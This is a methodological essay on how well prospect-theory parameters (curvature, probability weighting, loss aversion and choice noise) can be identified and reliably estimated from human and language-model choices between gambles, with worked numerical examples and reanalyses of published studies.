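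An example shows where the difference comes from. Offer these choosers a 50% chance of $100 or a 90% chance of $40. Using Prelec's weighting function, as Sloman and colleagues did, the probability of taking the $100 gamble is:

- 44.8% at α = 0.2 and 44.3% at α = 0.3
- 85% at α = 0.8 and 98% at α = 0.9

A change of 0.1 in α moves the choice probability by half a percentage point at the low end of its range and by about 12 points at the high end. A low exponent brings the values of all the amounts close together, so raising it slightly hardly changes any choice. Part of the effect comes from holding μ at 0.5 for everyone, because smaller value differences then also make choices more random.

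Sloman and colleagues then selected, from a pool of 1,000 gambles, the 200 whose choice probabilities were most sensitive to α between 0.1 and 0.3. Recovery improved when the true α was 0.2 or 0.5 but became slightly worse when it was 0.8. No gamble in the pool was at its most informative when α was exactly 0.2. When they estimated γ along with α, they recovered γ more accurately when α was 0.8 than when it was 0.5. Choosing gambles to reveal γ at α = 0.5 helped only when the true γ was 0.2.

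This makes choosers harder to compare. If one has an α of 0.3 and another 0.9, the same gambles measure the first chooser's α much less precisely, and probably its γ less precisely too. A recovery test run only at the 1992 human values would not reveal this problem.

### The same people a week later

If the parameters describe a person, they should be similar when that person is tested again. Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, had 64 people choose between pairs of gambles in two sessions a week apart. Each session had 138 pairs, 38 of which appeared in both sessions. Outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. They found that all the parameters correlated across sessions, particularly in a simple version of prospect theory.

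That counts against the most extreme scepticism, since estimates that were pure noise would not correlate between sessions. But the size of such a correlation depends on the estimator as well as on the people. Scheibehenne and Pachur reanalysed the same choices, first fitting each person separately and then everyone together with a hierarchical method. They also fitted a rival theory, the transfer-of-attention-exchange model. The correlation between sessions for that model's choice-sensitivity parameter was 0.74 with separate fits and 0.29 with the hierarchical fit, even though both used the same choices from the same people.

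The drop happened because the hierarchical method pulled extreme estimates towards the average, and a few people with high values in both weeks had been raising the correlation. Prospect theory's μ also became less stable by this measure. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute the strong pull to trade-offs between parameters. In prospect theory, the group-level estimates of α and μ had a correlation of −0.92. But when they measured the absolute difference between a person's two estimates relative to the average, the hierarchical estimates were more stable. Murphy and ten Brincke also report, in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2018), that pooling makes individual estimates more reliable.

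Even without pooling, estimation error lowers the correlation. If nobody changes between sessions and the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

(variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

In the coin-toss simulation with a true λ of 2.25, the middle 40% of estimates ranged from 1.99 to 2.62, about what a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 would give. If true λ also varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation between their estimates from two sessions would be only 0.5, even if no one's loss aversion changed. A researcher might easily mistake that for evidence that loss aversion fluctuates from week to week.

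Similar problems occur in research on choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, examined 11 models of such choices. When the same people answered different sets of questions, the resulting estimates were generally only weakly correlated. In simulations, parameter recovery ranged from very good to very poor, depending on the model and the design of the experiment.

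Defenders of prospect theory can answer that group estimates and predictions are much more reliable. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's separate fits, the median α went from 0.52 in the first week to 0.57 in the second, the median λ from 1.12 to 1.20, and the median μ from 0.46 to 0.44. Individual errors partly cancel in an average. Walasek and Stewart make the same point about their coin tosses. In their simulation, a single person's estimated λ had a standard deviation of 0.15, but the mean of 50 people had a standard error of only 0.02.

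Glöckner and Pachur found that parameters fitted to an individual predicted that person's choices better than a single fixed set of parameters, expected value or simple rules of thumb did. Taken together, the fitted parameters therefore contain information about the person, but good predictions don't show that each estimate is reliable. Scheibehenne and Pachur's two methods gave different values for λ, μ and the elevation of the weighting function, yet the average probabilities they assigned to people's actual choices in the second week differed by less than 0.003.

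Averaging across participants removes only errors that make the estimate too high for some people and too low for others. If most participants are reluctant to accept coin tosses and the model has no b, the group's estimated λ will be too high however many people take part.

### What carries over to language models

The algebra applies to language models as well as to people. Ross and colleagues used separate exponents for gains and losses in their equations for language models, so a λ from those equations would depend on the unit of money even if it could have been identified from their gambles. A model that tends to answer "reject", or to take the sure option in a tie as Marks and Vollberg's models did, presents the same difficulty as the reluctant human.

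A set of gambles also has the same weaknesses whether a person or a language model is choosing. If choices between the gambles barely vary with α around 0.2, they will give little information about the α of any chooser near that value. This matters more for language models than for people, because researchers have less idea in advance of where a model's parameters will lie.

The shortage of answers in human data is mostly not a problem with language models, and neither is fatigue. Asking a model about each of Walasek and Stewart's 64 tosses 256 times, as Wang and colleagues did with their questions, would give 16,384 answers. In Walasek and Stewart's simulation, the spread of the estimates shrank roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so here the middle half of the estimates would span about 0.013. That figure assumes that the answers are independent and vary, which is often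 not true of language models' answers.

It is less clear whether differences in noise between kinds of gamble carry over to language models. In *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods*, Balcombe and Fraser (2025) infer from their estimates that people find choices between gains easier than choices that involve losses. If language models show the same difference, it would distort Ge and colleagues' ratio of sensitivities.

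A person may change in the week between two tests, but a language model with the same weights, prompt and settings does not, so any difference between its two fits comes from random sampling or the estimator. Retesting is also much easier for a model to pass, because one that always repeats its answers will produce identical estimates even if they are wrong. A more demanding test is to split the gambles at random and fit each half separately. Walasek and Stewart cite a study by Stewart, Canic and Mullett that did this with human choices and found that the correlation between the two sets of estimates was "disturbingly low".

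## Can curvature be told apart from probability weighting?

Tversky and Kahneman's participants valued a 5% chance of $100 at about $14, nearly three times its average payoff. Prospect theory can explain this in two ways. The participants may have treated the 5% chance as if it were 14%, with every dollar counting the same (α = 1). Or they may have treated it as 5%, with each extra dollar counting for more than the one before (α = 1.52). Repeating the question would make the $14 estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

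### Gambles with one prize

Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and a chooser values it as much as a sure amount c. Since nothing has a value of zero, only the prize counts:

c^α = w(p) · x^α, so (c/x)^α = w(p)

Raising both sides of (c/x)^α = w(p) to any power k gives (c/x)^(kα) = w(p)^k. A chooser with curvature kα and weighting function w^k therefore has the same certainty equivalent c for every such gamble as one with α and w, and ranks the gambles in the same order. For example, a 30% chance of $40 is worth $12 to someone with α = 1 and w(p) = p, to someone with α = 0.5 and w(p) = √p, and to someone with α = 2 and w(p) = p².

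Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*, proved that a person's complete preferences among one-prize gambles determine the value and weighting functions, except for a common power applied to both and the arbitrary unit of value.

Noisy choices can help a little in telling the two choosers apart. The logit rule uses the difference between two values, and raising the values to a power changes some differences more than others. The two choosers could therefore have slightly different choice probabilities even though they rank the gambles identically. But this depends on the logit rule being correct. If the noise affected the logarithm of value instead, dividing μ by k would make the choice probabilities identical.

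Economists studying racetrack betting faced the same ambiguity. Bettors put too much money on longshots, either because they enjoy risk or because they overestimate small chances. A bet on a horse to win pays one prize or nothing, so data on such bets fit both explanations. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, distinguished them by also using other bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order. They tested whether each explanation of the win bets could also account for these compound bets, and the evidence favoured misperceived probabilities.

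A related problem arises when the prompt doesn't state the probabilities and the language model has to estimate them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods paper with an application to language models, treats choice sensitivity as identifiable in that setting but says the choices provide only weak information about the belief and utility parameters.

### How the weighting formula affects α

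Prelec's two-parameter function has the ambiguity built in. Raising it to the power k gives

w(p)^k = exp(−kδ(−ln p)^γ)

which is the same function with δ replaced by kδ. Doubling α and δ together therefore leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged. Taking logarithms twice shows what one-prize gambles do determine:

ln(−ln(c/x)) = ln(δ/α) + γ · ln(−ln p)

This is a straight line. Its slope gives γ and its height gives the ratio δ/α, but the line doesn't give δ or α separately.

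The ambiguity matters most for small chances. With α = 0.88, δ = 1 and γ = 0.65, a 1% chance of $100 is worth $4.66, and the 1% has a weight of 6.7%. With α = 2.64, δ = 3 and the same γ, the gamble is still worth $4.66, but the weight is only 0.03%. The same valuation therefore fits both a chooser who overweights the 1% chance almost sevenfold and one who nearly ignores it but whose value for money rises much faster than the size of the prize.

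Prelec showed that, for any α, a chooser with γ below 1 values a gain above its average payoff when the probability is small enough and below its average payoff when the probability is large. A researcher can therefore report this pattern of choices without deciding how much of it comes from the weights.

Fixing δ at 1 removes the ambiguity only by assumption, because the weight of a 36.8% chance is then 36.8% whatever γ is. If a chooser values that chance of $100 at $32.10, the fit must attribute the whole shortfall from the expected value of $36.80 to curvature, and it returns α = 0.88. It would return the same α for a chooser with a linear value function who gave the 36.8% chance a weight of 32.1%.

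Tversky and Kahneman's function also has one parameter, and raising it to a power generally gives a curve outside its family. One pair of α and γ can then fit best, but separating curvature from weighting still depends on the assumed shape of the weighting curve. A chooser with their 1992 medians for gains (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61) would value 10%, 50% and 90% chances of $100 at $14.82, $37.38 and $67.95. Fitting Prelec's one-parameter function to those answers with the straight line above gives α = 0.82 and γ = 0.52. This fit reproduces each answer to within a dollar, and real answers are rarely accurate enough to show which curve is right.

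Prelec warned that parametric estimates of the weighting function rely on "possibly incorrect functional forms" for both probability and money. The same objection applies to the 1992 benchmark. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn reanalysed Tversky and Kahneman's data with a method that makes fewer assumptions about these forms. They confirmed loss aversion but found less probability weighting, and they rejected the convex value function for losses that the original estimates imply.

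### A second prize

A gamble whose smaller prize is more than zero breaks the tie. Its certainty equivalent satisfies

c^α = w(p) · x^α + (1 − w(p)) · y^α

where y is the smaller prize. Raising w to a power no longer cancels the change in α, because the weight that the larger prize loses now goes to y instead of to nothing. The table compares the three choosers who agreed about the 30% chance of $40.

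| α | w(p) | 30% chance of $40, otherwise nothing | 30% chance of $40, otherwise $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | √p | $12.00 | $23.95 |
| 1 | p | $12.00 | $19.00 |
| 2 | p² | $12.00 | $15.33 |

Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that one accurate answer to a question with two prizes is enough to fix the common power. Every option in Wang and colleagues' gambles has two non-zero outcomes, so these gambles at least avoid the exact tie between curvature and probability weighting.

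Researchers can still lose the advantage by leaving probability weighting out of the model. Suppose a chooser has a linear value function and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. This chooser values an even chance of $40 or nothing at $16.83. A researcher who assumes that 50% has a weight of 0.5 will conclude that α is 0.80, and will get the same estimate whatever the size of the prize. If all the gambles are of this kind, the researcher will mistake probability weighting for curvature and have no way of noticing. Adding an even chance of $40 or $10 would reveal the mistake, because the chooser values it at $22.62, which would require an α of 0.52, and no single α fits both valuations.

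Marks and Vollberg left out probability weighting. Even the version they call full prospect theory has only four parameters: two curvatures, plus λ and μ. If a language model distorts the stated probabilities, the fit can account for the distortion only by changing those parameters.

Breaking the tie in principle doesn't guarantee that real answers will separate the two explanations. Cueva simulated choosers who valued 50 gambles with some random error. Half of the simulations used curvature with no weighting, and the other half used weighting with no curvature. He then fitted both models and checked which one the standard selection methods preferred. One of these methods was cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the answers and tests it on the rest. The success rates for cross-validation were:

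| Gambles | Picked curvature when it was true | Picked weighting when it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes from 0 to 1, probabilities from 10% to 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Prizes from 0.3 to 0.7, same probabilities | 56% | 97% |
| Prizes from 0 to 1, probabilities from 32% to 42% | 99% | 49% |

With a wide range of prizes and probabilities, 50 answers were plenty. When the prizes were close together, the value function was nearly straight over their range whatever α was, and cross-validation found true curvature little more than half the time. Two other common criteria, AIC and BIC, found it 88% of the time in these narrow designs. The simulations were easier than the usual task because each fit had only one unknown parameter and Cueva had fixed the size of the error.

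Price lists have a similar weakness. A widely used list from the economists Holt and Laury keeps the prizes the same in every row and changes only their probabilities. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, found that this list measured probability weighting more accurately than curvature, although many researchers use it to measure curvature. They also found that an alternative list measured curvature more accurately than probability weighting.

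Even with good human data, whether the model chosen for a person includes curvature can depend on the selection criterion. Cueva reanalysed certainty equivalents from 179 people, each of whom had valued 50 gambles. His preferred criterion, which penalises a model for the range of data it could fit, selected models with probability weighting and no curvature for 142 of them. AIC, which penalises only the number of parameters, selected those models for just 82 people and the fullest version of prospect theory for most of the others.

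Averaging answers can also make curvature look like probability weighting. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) showed that someone who never distorts probabilities, but whose curvature varies at random, can have average certainty equivalents that look exactly like a distorted weighting function. Suppose α is 1/3 in half of the answers and 3 in the rest. The average certainty equivalents for 10%, 50% and 90% chances of $100 are then $23, $46 and $85, which resembles the familiar pattern of overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones. Anyone who averages a language model's answers over many runs or personas should therefore look at the individual answers before interpreting γ.

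### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues put their three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. The gain versions were:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked the language models for. In another condition, they replaced the stated probabilities with a history of payoffs. The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, while the conversational models were less consistent.

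The paper's preferred fit, with separate sensitivities for gains and losses, uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. Every gamble with stated probabilities has at most one non-zero outcome, so the curvature α and the weighting parameter γ can be separated only through the shape of that function.

Consider a language model that always takes the better average: the 33% chance of $100, the 80% chance of $5,000 and the 20% chance of $4. Prospect theory predicts these choices when three conditions hold:

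α · ln(100/96) > ln(w(0.34)/w(0.33))

α · ln(5000/3500) > −ln w(0.80)

α · ln(7/4) < ln(w(0.20)/w(0.10))

With undistorted probabilities (γ = 1), the conditions become α > 0.73, α > 0.63 and α < 1.24, so any α between 0.73 and 1.24 predicts every choice correctly. The loss versions add no further conditions, because changing the sign of both options reverses which one is better but leaves the conditions unchanged.

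Other values of γ work too, each with its own range of α:

| γ | Values of α that predict all the choices |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 to 1.24 |
| 1.16 | 0.87 to 1.48 |
| 2.00 | 1.61 to 2.64 |

If Tversky and Kahneman's function is correct, no α fits the choices when γ is below about 0.79, so the choices rule out strong overweighting of small chances but not strong underweighting. With Prelec's two-parameter function, they rule out neither, because any α can fit if δ changes with it.

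The region includes α = 0.87 with γ = 0.81, which would usually be read as diminishing sensitivity to money and overweighting of small probabilities. It also includes α = 1.33 with γ = 1.16, which would be read as increasing sensitivity to money and underweighting of small probabilities.

### Opposite estimates for the same behaviour

Both combinations appear in Ge and colleagues' results. The table gives their estimates for stated probabilities, with 95% intervals from the parametric bootstrap. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed choice rates.

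| Chooser | α | 95% interval for α | γ | 95% interval for γ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1.28 to 1.35 | 0.81 | 1.14 to 1.22 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.33 | 1.28 to 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.13 to 1.22 | 0.001 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 1.33 | 1.28 to 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.14 to 1.22 | 0.000 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.32 to 3.59 | 0.79 | 0.01 to 2.21 | 0.004 |

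The correlation between predicted and observed choice rates rounded to 1.00 for all four language models. The models behaved almost identically, yet the estimates suggest risk aversion for two of them and risk seeking for the other two.

GPT-5.1's estimates are outside their own intervals, which is unexpected because the bootstrap simulates its data from those estimates. The intervals match those of Olmo-3-32B-Think, whose estimates were α = 1.33 and γ = 1.16. The most likely explanation is that Ge and colleagues' search found one solution for the main results and the other for the intervals. When they fitted the standard version of prospect theory, which includes λ, to GPT-5.1's choices, they obtained the same values as for Olmo-3-32B-Think, with an error of 0.002.

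The intervals are narrow because the refits stayed close to one solution. Values of α well below 1 predict the same choices as values in the interval of 1.28 to 1.35, so the data determine α less precisely than the interval suggests. The Olmo results alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect this.

The limit on sensitivity is another reason the fit would return α = 1.33 for a language model that simply calculates averages. If Ge and colleagues scaled the payoffs within each pair, as their very small errors imply, a chooser with α = 1, γ = 1 and the maximum sensitivity of 1,000 would take the 33% chance of $100 only 97.3% of the time, because the two options are so close in value. With α = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, it would do so 99.6% of the time. The apparently risk-seeking parameters therefore fit a model that calculates perfectly slightly better than the risk-neutral ones do.

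The payoff histories support this interpretation. For each pair, Ge and colleagues generated eight histories of 20 or 100 payoffs. The observed frequencies varied by chance, so the language models faced a much wider variety of gambles. GPT-5.1's estimates from the histories were α = 1.01 (interval 0.99 to 1.03) and γ = 0.99 (0.96 to 1.02), and both intervals include 1. Reading a history is a different task from reading a probability, so this isn't a clean comparison, but we would expect these estimates from a model that calculates averages, once the gambles are varied enough to reveal it.

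The human estimates need even more caution. Ge and colleagues observed that α and γ were comparable for people and most language models, and suggested that people and these models had similar risk preferences and probability weighting. But the human intervals run from extreme diminishing sensitivity to extreme increasing sensitivity for α, and from almost flat probability weights to strong underweighting of small chances for γ. Because the human estimates are so uncertain, their similarity to the models' estimates is very weak evidence of similar preferences.

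### Does a language model overweight small chances?

The claim that a language model overweights small chances is usually based on an estimate of γ below 1. GPT-5.1's choices between stated probabilities don't support that claim, because a fit with γ above 1 is equally good.

The two fits also show why the claim is easy to misread as a prediction about behaviour. The table gives the certainty equivalents each fit implies for different chances of winning $100.

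| Chance of $100 | Average payoff | α = 0.87, γ = 0.81 | α = 1.33, γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.34 | $1.81 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.60 | $13.84 |
| 50% | $50.00 | $43.51 | $58.70 |
| 80% | $80.00 | $70.40 | $86.49 |

A 1% chance has a weight of 2.4% when γ = 0.81 and 0.5% when γ = 1.16. Yet the chooser with γ = 1.16 would pay more for that chance, because the curvature of its value function more than makes up for the low weight. So we can't tell from γ alone whether a language model will buy lottery tickets.

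The two fits differ by $15 in how they value a 50% chance of $100, so two more questions would have ruled out both. A chooser who goes by expected value prefers this gamble to a sure $48, but the fit with α = 0.87 predicts the sure amount. The same chooser prefers a sure $55 to the gamble, but the fit with α = 1.33 predicts the gamble.

The evidence for overweighting among the conversational models is mixed. Ge and colleagues reported that, with payoff histories, most of these models overweighted small probabilities to some degree. DeepSeek-Chat was one of them, with γ = 0.72 (interval 0.68 to 0.78). But when the standard version of prospect theory was fitted to the same choices, its γ was 2.51, indicating strong underweighting, and the error was slightly lower (0.039 instead of 0.048). GPT-4.1's γ was below 1 in both versions, at 0.74 and 0.64, so at least the direction of its weighting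 doesn't depend on how the fit handles losses.

Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between stated probabilities are better evidence of overweighting. Its γ was 0.80 in one version and 0.83 in the other, and its α was 0.89 and 0.92. But this agreement depends on Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, which both versions use. With γ = 0.80, a 10% chance has a weight of 14.4%. We can multiply α by 1.25 and raise every weight to the power 1.25 without changing the ranking of one-prize gambles. That raises α to 1.11 and lowers the weight of the 10% chance to 8.9%, which is underweighting.

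## Can curvature be told apart from noise?

Suppose a language model takes the better of two gambles only 60% of the time. It may value the gambles quite differently but choose erratically, meaning its choice sensitivity, μ, is low. Or it may value them almost equally because its α is low, so large amounts count for little more than small ones. A low α and a low μ both move choices towards 50%, so a fit can often make up for a wrong value of one by changing the other. Some fits to language models don't estimate μ at all, which leaves α to account for the noise.

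### How α and μ offset each other

The trade-off is easiest to see in a choice between two sure amounts, x and y, because probability weighting then plays no part. The logit rule depends on μ(x^α − y^α). If both amounts are close to some amount m, the value function is nearly straight between them, with a slope of αm^(α−1), so

μ(x^α − y^α) ≈ μ · αm^(α−1) · (x − y)

Choices between amounts near m therefore reveal little more than the product μαm^(α−1), the chooser's sensitivity per dollar. At m = 50, a chooser with α = 1 and μ = 0.1 has a sensitivity of 0.1. A chooser with α = 0.5 and μ = 1.41 has the same sensitivity, because 1.41 × 0.5 × 50^(−0.5) is also 0.1. If the second chooser's α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, μ has to fall from 1.41 to 0.80 to keep the sensitivity the same.

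The two choosers differ only at stakes other than $50. The table shows how often each takes the larger of two amounts that are $2 apart.

| Choice | α = 1, μ = 0.1 | α = 0.5, μ = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 or $4 | 55% | 65% |
| $51 or $49 | 55% | 55% |
| $501 or $499 | 55% | 52% |

A wide range of stakes helps separate curvature from noise because a $2 difference matters equally at every level when α = 1, but matters less as the amounts grow when α = 0.5. This method assumes that μ is the same at all stakes. If a language model makes more mistakes with large numbers for a reason unrelated to curvature, the extra mistakes will look like diminishing sensitivity, and the estimated α will be too low.

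The table also shows a weakness of the logit rule. It gives a 45% chance of choosing $49 over $51, but hardly anyone would choose the smaller amount that often. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) points out that a model with only this kind of noise predicts that people will choose plainly inferior options far more often than they do.

Gambles provide a second way to tell curvature from noise, because α also affects how much a chooser dislikes risk. Suppose the same two choosers can take either a sure $50 or an even chance of $45 or $55. The chooser with α = 1 takes the gamble 50% of the time, and the one with α = 0.5 takes it 49.7% of the time. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 100,000 answers. If the gamble is instead an even chance of $10 or $90, the rates are 50% and 26%, and a few dozen answers are enough. The trade-off between α and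 μ is therefore a case of weak identification, and its severity depends on how widely the amounts vary, both within gambles and between them.

The unit of money affects the comparison as well. Restating amounts in cents changes μ, and the size of the change depends on α:

| Unit | μ when α = 1 | μ when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Dollars | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| Thousands of dollars | 100 | 44.7 |

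Each column describes a single chooser whose behaviour doesn't change with the unit of money. The chooser with α = 0.5 has the higher μ in cents and dollars, but the lower μ in thousands of dollars. A higher μ therefore doesn't mean that one language model is more decisive than another, unless the two have about the same α. Zilker (2022), in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, cites several papers on the dependence between value functions and logit rules, including Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2018).

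### What the trade-off does to estimates

*Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, 2022) argues that strong correlations between parameters are especially likely in any model that combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. The strong negative correlation between α and μ in Scheibehenne and Pachur's estimates is one example. The paper reports such correlations in cumulative prospect theory and in models of how people sort objects into categories and recall lists of words, so the problem comes from the structure of the models rather than from anything specific to gambling.

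Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues then simulated a generic choice model and found that the correlations made estimates less accurate. They also made it harder to detect differences between groups or relationships between a parameter and an outside variable. Studies of language models usually look for these effects, such as a difference in α between two models or a change in α when the prompt assigns a persona. If a persona only makes a model's answers more erratic, researchers may mistake this for a change in risk attitude when their fit separates α from μ poorly.

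One proposal is to change how the choice model represents noise, for example by using a constant error rate, often called a trembling hand. The chooser then takes the lower-valued option with a fixed probability, regardless of the difference in value, so multiplying every value by 10 has no effect on the predictions. The trade-off between curvature and noise disappears because α can affect choices only by changing which option has the higher value.

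A constant error rate can make probability weighting harder to detect, which Zilker illustrates with a choice between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. With α = 0.88, the 20% chance has the higher value both without probability weighting and with Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61. If the error rate is 10%, both versions predict that the chooser takes it 90% of the time, so we can't use the answers to distinguish them. Under the logit rule with μ = 5, the predictions are 53% without weighting and 64% with it. In Zilker's simulations, comparisons between expected utility theory and prospect theory gave substantially stronger evidence with the logit rule than with a constant error rate.

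The logit rule extracts more information from the same answers because it also uses their consistency. That information is useful only if consistency depends on the difference in value in the way the logit rule assumes. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues reanalysed two sets of human choices with versions of the model that reduce the correlations, and this could lead to different conclusions about the parameters. Anyone who reports α from a logit fit should therefore check whether a different choice rule gives a similar estimate.

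### Noise in the parameters themselves

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also propose letting the parameters vary from one choice to the next. Bhatia and Loomes show what can go wrong when the parameters vary but the fitted model assumes they are constant. They distinguish response noise, which enters after the chooser has valued the options, from preference noise, which is variation in α or γ. The logit rule represents only response noise.

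In an example from Bhatia and Loomes, a chooser decides between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. With α fixed at 0.9 and μ = 1, the chooser is mildly risk averse and takes the gamble 43% of the time. When α instead varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, its average is still 0.9, but the chooser takes the gamble slightly more than half the time and looks risk seeking.

This happens because value differences grow quickly with α. At α = 0.4, the sure $5 is worth only 0.65 units more than the gamble, so the chooser still takes the gamble 34% of the time. At α = 1.4, the gamble is worth 3.04 units more, and the chooser takes it 95% of the time. The moments when the chooser is risk seeking therefore affect the choices more than the moments when it is risk averse.

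Variation in γ can make an undistorted chooser appear to overweight small chances. Take a simplified version of another of their examples, a 1% chance of $10 against a sure 10 cents, for a chooser with α = 1 and Prelec's weighting function. Suppose γ is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, so it averages 1:

- When γ is 0.5, the 1% chance has a weight of 11.7%. The gamble is worth $1.17, and the chooser takes it 74% of the time.
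- When γ is 1.5, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But the chooser can only be 10 cents worse off by taking it, so still does so 48% of the time.

Overall, the chooser takes the gamble 61% of the time, which looks like a taste for long shots.

Bhatia and Loomes simulated choosers with both kinds of noise and fitted a model with response noise only. The fit underestimated the risk aversion of very risk-averse choosers. It also made risk-neutral choosers look risk averse, along with some mildly risk-seeking ones with an average α of 1.1 or 1.2. When they varied γ instead, the estimate was too low at every true value tested, so choosers with no average distortion appeared to overweight small chances. A model with both kinds of noise recovered the parameters well.

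Differences in noise can also reverse a comparison of two choosers' risk aversion. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, one chooser takes the even chance of $10 in 53% of choices and another in 47%, so the first seems less risk averse. But if only the first chooser's α fluctuates, its average could be about 0.90 and the other's 0.95, which would make the first more risk averse.

A language model's weights don't change between queries, but researchers often combine answers from different prompts. Ge and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to each model's answers across all their prompt formats, although the conversational models' choices depended strongly on the order of the options. If a model behaves as though it had one α when the safer option comes first and a different α when that option comes second, pooling the answers creates variation much like preference noise. Fitting each prompt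 format separately would show whether this happens.

Bhatia and Loomes describe their work as an existence proof and say that the size of the bias in a given study is hard to predict. They note that researchers cannot yet determine the right noise model from choice data alone. Their remedy therefore replaces one assumption about noise with a more flexible one, which may also be wrong.

### Fixing μ with amounts in dollars

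Wang and colleagues presented their 35 pairs of gambles to seven language models and estimated α, γ and λ for each model, using a choice rule that fixes μ at 1. They told the five open-weight models to answer without reasoning and allowed GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason but not to calculate expected values.

The estimates of α were close together, from 0.429 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.598 for Qwen2.5-32B, and all were below Wang and colleagues' human benchmark of 0.670. A lower α means more risk aversion about gains, so by this measure the models are more risk averse than people. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the models' risk aversion as consistent and slightly weaker than people's.

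Fixing μ at 1 may explain at least part of this pattern. The first pair in the set is:

- Option K: a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10.
- Option U: a 10% chance of $68 and a 90% chance of $5.

Without probability weighting, K is worth 19 and U is worth 11.3 when α = 1. The difference is 7.7, so a chooser with μ = 1 would take K 99.95% of the time. When α = 0.5, K is worth 4.11 and U is worth 2.84, so a chooser with the same μ would take K 78% of the time.

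Suppose a risk-neutral language model takes K 78% of the time because it answers erratically. Its true parameters would be α = 1 and μ = 0.165. But if μ is fixed at 1, α = 1 predicts only about one U in 2,200 answers. Fitting a language model that chooses U more often than that requires a different α or γ, and lowering α is a direct way to bring the predicted share of K down to 78%.

The same thing happens across all 14 pairs in the first list, where U's larger prize rises from $68 to $1,700. Suppose two choosers are risk neutral, with α = 1 and no probability weighting. If we fit α alone to their expected choice shares by maximum likelihood, with μ fixed at 1, the best value is about 0.61 for a chooser with μ = 0.1 and about 0.55 for a noisier one with μ = 0.05. Both values are close to those Wang and colleagues reported, even though neither chooser is risk averse. Estimating γ as well,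 as they did, would change these numbers, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

In another part of their study, they replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely", choosing phrases that each language model treated as roughly equivalent to the original probabilities, and refitted the parameters. The table shows α for two of the models alongside McFadden's R², which measures how much better the fit predicts the choices than a 50% guess for every question. A value of 0 means it does no better.

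| Where phrases replaced percentages | Mistral-7B: α | Mistral-7B: R² | Qwen2.5-7B: α | Qwen2.5-7B: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.534 | 0.132 | 0.429 | 0.116 |
| Option K, gain questions only | 0.566 | 0.162 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Option K, all questions | 0.571 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.011 |
| Option U | 0.384 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.001 |
| Both options | 0.444 | 0.130 | 0.344 | 0.032 |

For both models, α is lower in the conditions where the fit predicts the choices less well. We would expect this if α were capturing noise that μ should capture. As α approaches 0, every positive amount has a value close to 1, so all gambles over gains are worth about the same and the predicted choice shares approach 50%. With μ fixed, a very low α is the main way to fit gain choices that the equations can't otherwise predict.

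Choices can follow a pattern even when prospect theory predicts them poorly. When the phrases were in option U, the fit missed Qwen2.5-7B's choice shares by 39 percentage points on average. Many of those shares must have been far from 50%, so the model was probably following some pattern that prospect theory couldn't capture. The estimate of 0.010 reflects the equations' failure to fit these choices, not the extreme risk aversion it would conventionally indicate.

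The pattern in the table doesn't prove that noise lowered α, because a chooser whose α really was low would also be harder to predict when μ is 1. Qwen2.5-32B also doesn't follow the pattern, since its highest α, 0.647, came from a condition with one of its lowest R² values.

Jia and colleagues' results also suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the curvature. They estimated curvature from switching points, without a logit rule, and still obtained values of α well below 1. Claude 3 Opus's α barely varied between runs, so it is hard to attribute to erratic answers. However, Jia and colleagues tested different language models, and their estimates of α depend on the assumed form of probability weighting.

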